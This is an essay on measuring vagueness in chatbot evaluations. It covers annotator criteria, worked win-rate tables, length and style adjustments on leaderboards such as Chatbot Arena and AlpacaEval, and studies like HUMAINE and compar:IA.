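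AA-Omniscience is a limited guide to ordinary chat. Models can't look anything up during the test, and the questions are deliberately hard, so the rates don't show how often everyday replies contain invented details. The net score also gives a rough figure such as "25" no more credit than "I don't know," although the rough figure would be enough for many users.

### Three questions for annotators

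An annotator can use three questions to decide whether a general reply is a fault:

1. Was a more specific reply available? The annotator should write one down. Anything that the chatbot's safety rules forbid counts as unavailable.
2. Would it have been supported? The support can come from the conversation, a source the chatbot had, or well-established knowledge.
3. Did the user need it? The extra detail should help the user understand, decide or do something, or give them the kind of conversation they wanted.

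The general reply is a fault only if all three answers are yes. Here is how the rule applies to four examples:

- A user who is telling a story over several messages writes, "So then the landlord rang at midnight." The chatbot answers, "Oh no, go on." It could have asked whether the call was about the leak from the user's first message, but the user is about to explain anyway. The reply isn't a fault, because the user didn't need a more specific one.
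- A user asks, "What will my sister call her baby?" and the chatbot answers, "I don't know." The annotator could write "Probably Emma," but nothing supports it, so the reply isn't a fault.
- A user asks how to read a partner's messages secretly. The chatbot explains in general terms how phones protect messages and says that it won't give instructions for getting around this. Instructions may exist, but the safety rules forbid them, so the reply isn't a fault.
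- The gardener asks why the tomato seedlings have turned purple underneath and gets the numbered plan about light, water and gradual adjustment. "Probably the cold soil" was available, what gardeners know about phosphorus supports it, and the gardener needed a cause. The plan is a fault.

Unless annotators write the alternative down, they are comparing the reply with something they only vaguely imagine. The alternative doesn't have to be a complete answer. If the gardener asks whether a variety goes purple naturally, "I don't know, but the seed packet may say" is more useful than "I don't know" and needs no guess. Annotators also can't see whether a chatbot could have answered. If it replies "I don't know" to a question with a well-known answer, they should record missing knowledge separately from vagueness, so that the score doesn't encourage guessing.

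Nobody appears to have tested this rule, but annotators can agree about similar distinctions. In the larger experiment by Bavelas and colleagues, two analysts used a formal decision tree to label responses generic or specific, and they agreed on 95% of them. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.84, compared with 0.30 for specificity in the Meena evaluation. Nods and winces are probably easier to classify than chatbot replies, and annotators may disagree more about what a user needed. To find where the instructions need more examples, an evaluator could have two annotators label the same hundred replies and compare their answers to each question.

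## Comparing two chatbots once vagueness is measured

Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B in 56% of comparisons, and A's replies are usually vaguer. A may have won because it makes sense more often, because its answers are better, or because the judges prefer vague replies. The win rate combines these effects, but an evaluator can separate them, at least roughly, by labeling the replies.

### The procedure in order

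1. Fix the question that the judges answer. "Which reply would help this person more?" suits a chatbot that gives advice, and "Which one would you rather keep talking to?" suits a companion. The wording can change the winner, as it did in the experiments by See and colleagues.
2. Enter a constant-reply bot, such as GenericBot, against both chatbots to find the floor.
3. Ask other people to label every reply as nonsensical, generic or specific. They should see the conversation and one reply, but not the rival reply or the votes.
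4. Sort the comparisons by their two labels and count each chatbot's wins in every group.
5. Report these counts beside the total.

The judges who choose between replies shouldn't also label them as vague or specific, because their ratings tend to follow their overall preference. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes an ongoing study in which people talk to two anonymous chatbots, compare them on four qualities such as task performance and communication style, and pick an overall winner. A single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the five answers, so people were mostly recording one general impression. Judges who had just voted for a reply might well call it specific because they liked it.

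### A thousand comparisons

In this invented example, A wins 560 of 1,000 comparisons and B wins 440. To keep the table short, the example assumes that A always makes sense and that, when B also makes sense, A's reply is specific only if B's is too.

| Group | Comparisons | A wins | B wins | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B makes no sense | 180 | 170 | 10 | +160 |
| Both make sense, only B is specific | 450 | 250 | 200 | +50 |
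| Both are specific | 220 | 80 | 140 | −60 |
| Both make sense, neither is specific | 150 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| All | 1,000 | 560 | 440 | +120 |

A's overall lead of 120 is 160 + 50 − 60 − 30. The 160 comes from the 180 comparisons in which A made sense and B didn't, so it reflects reliability. The 50 comes from comparisons between a generic reply and a specific one. Judges chose the generic reply more often than not, so this part of the lead may reflect a taste for vagueness. B led by 60 and 30 when the two replies were equally specific or equally generic. Without the 180 comparisons in which B made no sense, B would lead 430 to 390.

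These figures could give B's developers an incentive to make its replies vaguer. Suppose they made B generic in the 450 comparisons where only B had been specific, and the votes then split as they did when neither reply was specific. B would win 270 of the 450 instead of 200 and overtake A by 510 to 490 overall, without answering any question better.

But the lead of 50 doesn't prove that judges prefer vague replies. Its standard error is about 21, so the true lead could plausibly be from 9 to 91. The judges may also have been reacting to mistakes. Suppose a fact-checker finds false details in 90 of B's 450 specific replies, and A won 75 of those 90 comparisons but lost the other 360 by 175 to 185. Judges would then have been punishing errors, and would have shown no preference for vague replies when the details were right.

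In other cases the general reply may have been the right one. An evaluator can check a sample of A's 250 wins to see whether a more specific reply was available, supported and needed. Differences in length or layout could also explain some of the votes, and matched pairs are the best way to rule them out. If the judge is a model, there is more reason to doubt a lead like this, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that preference models chose vague rewrites more often than people did.

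Vagueness also affects which group a comparison falls into. A generic reply contains little that could be nonsensical, so some of A's lead in reliability may come from being vague. If A had tried to answer the 180 messages specifically, it might have failed on many of them too. A may give specific replies only when the message is easy, so B's 64% win rate when both were specific is weak evidence of what would happen if A became more specific everywhere.

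Randomisation would solve this problem. For each message, the evaluator could toss a coin to decide whether to tell a chatbot to give a specific answer or only general advice, and then count every reply, including the nonsensical ones. The difference in win rate between the two instructions would then reflect both the errors that come from trying to be specific and the judges' reaction to specific replies.

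### Adjusting for length and style

Leaderboards usually deal with unwanted influences by adjusting for them statistically, without splitting the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group then running Chatbot Arena did this. It added a style term to the difference in strength, $s_A - s_B$, in the Bradley–Terry formula $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)$$

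Here $z$ is the difference in style between the two replies, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that difference predicts the vote. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, a difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens. All the strengths and $\gamma$ are estimated together, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks chatbots by strength alone.

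Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so between equally strong chatbots, a reply longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of the time. Lists, headers and bold type each had a coefficient of 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long replies tend to contain more lists. Adjusting for length and formatting together lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

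Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjusted AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges replies to 805 instructions. They wanted to estimate the win rate that a chatbot would have if its replies were as long as its fixed opponent's. In simplified notation, their formula is

$$P(\text{chatbot wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}}\right) + \psi d_x\right)$$

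Here $\theta$ is the chatbot's general advantage, $\Delta$ is the difference in length, sd is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the weights for length and difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions.

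Before the adjustment, one GPT-4 version won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although an improvement of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate the adjusted win rate. They cut most of GPT-4's replies down to a few characters and left whole only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The real win rate was 3.7%, but the formula treated the losses as an effect of the replies' shortness and gave an adjusted win rate of 25.9%. A safeguard reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

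### Why specificity is different from length

An evaluator could add specificity to the same formula. For the 820 comparisons in which A and B both make sense, $z$ is −1 when only B is specific and 0 otherwise. A won 140 of the 370 comparisons with $z = 0$, so $s_A - s_B = \ln(140/230) \approx -0.50$. When only B was specific, A's log odds of winning were $\ln(250/200) \approx 0.22$, so $\gamma$ is about −0.72. Setting $z$ to zero everywhere lowers A's win rate in these comparisons from 48% to 38%.

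This adjustment can hide a real difference in quality, though it may look fair in this example, where the judges favoured the vaguer reply. Suppose chatbots C and D tie 185–185 when they are equally specific, and C wins 300–150 when only C is specific. C wins 59% of the 820 comparisons, yet the adjustment makes the two chatbots equal. If the users needed those specific replies, C was better, and the formula has removed the advantage that made it so.

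An adjustment is safest when the feature can't make a reply better, such as the side of the screen on which the reply appears. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site found a bias towards the left-hand reply in some of its votes and added a term to remove it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar adjustment for loading time.

Length is a harder case, because a longer reply may contain either padding or more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Replies repeated three times, which were longer but no more informative, lost to the originals more often than they won. GPT-4's deliberately detailed replies beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. The researchers concluded that length affects win rates mainly because longer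 replies contain more information.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about six LLM judges that graded answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, because they met more of the criteria. But a group of answer sheets averaging about 520 characters per answer scored no better than a group averaging about 230 (0.868 compared with 0.875).

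Length and quality are sometimes almost impossible to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers had a model rewrite outputs to reverse the length difference, but rewriting can also change the quality.

Specificity is even more closely tied to quality. "Probably the cold soil" is useful to the gardener because it names a cause. An adjustment that didn't account for this would reduce the penalty for a chatbot that gave vague replies whenever it didn't know the answer, just as the length adjustment reduced the penalty for replies that Dubois and colleagues had cut short.

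The data may not support an adjustment for vagueness. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a chatbot's replies are always longer than its opponent's, nobody can reliably estimate how it would do at the opponent's length. Similarly, if a chatbot is never specific, no formula can determine how judges would have rated specific replies from it.

These choices can change rankings substantially, as data from compar:IA show. The website, run by the French government, works much like Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, used 127,092 votes to adjust its ranking for formatting, length and language, which moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The site's own leaderboard offers a simpler adjustment. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

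Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear evidence that adjusted rankings measure ability better, though a higher place for GPT-5.3 may look more plausible. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the rankings' correlation with each of the seven ability tests they checked, but each difference could have been due to chance.

Their full adjustment may also have already accounted for some specificity. It included variety of vocabulary, and a one-standard-deviation difference in that feature was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. The researchers warn that this feature may partly reflect technical or topic-specific words, which a specific reply is likely to contain.

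### Giving judges the missing background

Judges can't always tell whether a general reply is good enough, because they may not know what the user needed. "Is coffee good for you?" could come from a healthy student or from someone with high blood pressure. "It's fine for most people in moderation" answers the student well enough, but doesn't tell the other person whether coffee is safe with high blood pressure.

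Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested what happens when evaluators supply this background. They began with 3,580 messages from five collections, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, and kept the 1,881 that three language models all considered underspecified. For background, the models wrote follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes."

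Three pairs of chatbots with neighbouring ranks on Chatbot Arena answered the messages. In one condition neither the chatbots nor the judges had the background, in another only the judges had it, and in the third both did. For each pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 examples, giving 2,700 ratings in all. Five LLM judges also compared each pair's replies. The table gives the two chatbots' win rates in percent, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

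| Chatbots | Judges | No background | Judges had it | Judges and chatbots had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLMs | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | LLMs | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
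| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | LLMs | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When only the judges had the background, the chatbots' replies were still written without it, so the change in win rates came from the judging. The LLM judges reversed their preference in two pairs of chatbots and favoured one chatbot in the third pair, which had been nearly tied. Human judges kept the same favourite in all three pairs. They reversed their preference in two pairs only when the chatbots also had the background and could tailor their replies. These human reversals are less certain than the LLM judges' results, because each is about two standard errors if the conditions are treated as independent samples.

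Agreement among LLM judges also rose by 8 to 11 points when only the judges had the background. Agreement among human judges rose by 3 to 5 points, which could have been chance. With the background, both kinds of judge cited style, tone or length less often when explaining their choices.

The background may not explain the whole change in votes, because people who had it also had to check each reply against every follow-up answer before they voted. This checking alone could have changed their votes. Language models invented the background, though human checkers considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important. The results show that a ranking can depend on information that judges usually lack, but not that vague replies lost votes, because Malaviya and colleagues didn't label replies as vague or specific.

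Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer chatbots. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports a related test in which LLM judges decided whether requests and replies were safe. Information explaining the request consistently helped the judges on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. Evaluators should therefore test whether such information helps on a sample of messages before paying to write it for all of them.

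### Do people reward substance?

Users who judge replies to their own messages already know the background. HUMAINE collected 50,769 decisive votes from 23,707 people in the UK and the US, who talked to 51 models about subjects they chose. LLM judges then scored the conversations for features such as flattery, length and how well the reply achieved the user's goal.

Prolific separates "taste wins," in which the more effective reply won without being longer or more flattering, from "cheap wins," in which a less effective reply won and was longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common, but together the two kinds make up only about a quarter of the votes, and the ratio seems to be falling. The share of cheap wins rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 to nearly 9% in 2026, while the lead of taste wins over cheap wins shrank from about 10 percentage points to 6, which implies a recent ratio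 of about 1.7.

The feature closest to specificity was how well a reply was grounded in the user's situation. Among replies that achieved the user's goal equally well, a reply that scored one standard deviation higher on grounding had 17% higher odds of winning, which turns an even contest into 54% to 46%. Longer replies had slightly lower odds. The grounding result counts against a general preference for vague replies, at least among people judging their own conversations.

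This evidence isn't conclusive, because the scores came from LLM judges, which can themselves mistake a tidy, vague answer for an effective one. Prolific also tried to predict votes from features such as whether a reply was personal to the user or committed to a recommendation. When LLM judges scored these features without knowing which chatbot had won, adding the scores made the predictions 1.4 points worse, and even the best predictors were right only about 66% of the time. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so other researchers can't check by labeling the replies themselves.

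Flattery and overconfidence still helped replies win. More flattering replies had 12% higher odds of winning when the same two models were compared, and replies with better-judged confidence had 9% lower odds. A chatbot could therefore lose votes for saying "probably" when it was right to be unsure.

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who run compar:IA, are more cautious about their voters. In *compar:IA*, they warn that users may favour longer, more confident or emoji-filled replies even when the information is about as good. Some may not read both replies. The site's users are volunteers, and it collects no personal details about them. Many may type short messages to test the models rather than to get an answer they need. They may also avoid questions about their work, because the site can publish what they write. Termignon and colleagues add that choosing between two replies can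 hide faults that both share, such as missing facts.

Most of these are warnings rather than measurements, but Zilinskas and colleagues later measured some of the effects. Longer replies did better, unlike in HUMAINE, with 8.3% higher odds of winning per standard deviation of length. Bold type raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one message, but only by 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of varied vocabulary was almost the same in both cases. This fits the idea that quick votes depend more on appearance, although users chose how long to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

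HUMAINE and compar:IA differ in language, recruitment and how people use the chatbots. Any of these differences could explain why length helped on one but not the other, so an evaluator can't assume that judges in a new comparison will reward substance as often as HUMAINE's did.

### What to publish with a win rate

A report of a win rate should include the question the judges were asked, who the judges were, and their background. It should also give the number of comparisons and ties, a margin of error, and the constant-reply bot's win rate against each chatbot. Finally, it should give each chatbot's shares of nonsensical, generic and specific replies, the votes for each pairing of those labels (such as generic against specific), and a separate score for factual accuracy.

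An evaluator who adjusts for length or formatting should report the raw result beside the adjusted one, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. Arena already publishes its text ranking with and without style control. It also reports the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which discourages readers from making too much of a small lead.

For the invented comparison, a short version might read as follows (the results for the stock reply are also invented):

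Crowdworkers chose the reply they thought would help the user more, and A won 56% of 1,000 comparisons (95% interval 53% to 59%). A stock reply won 12% of comparisons against A and 27% against B. A's replies always made sense, but 18% of B's did not. A won 56% of comparisons when only B was specific, 36% when both were, and 40% when neither was. Fact-checkers found errors in 20% of the 450 replies from comparisons where only B was specific.

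A company that needs a chatbot to make sense every time could reasonably choose A on these figures. Someone who wants specific answers and can recognise a nonsensical one might do better with B.
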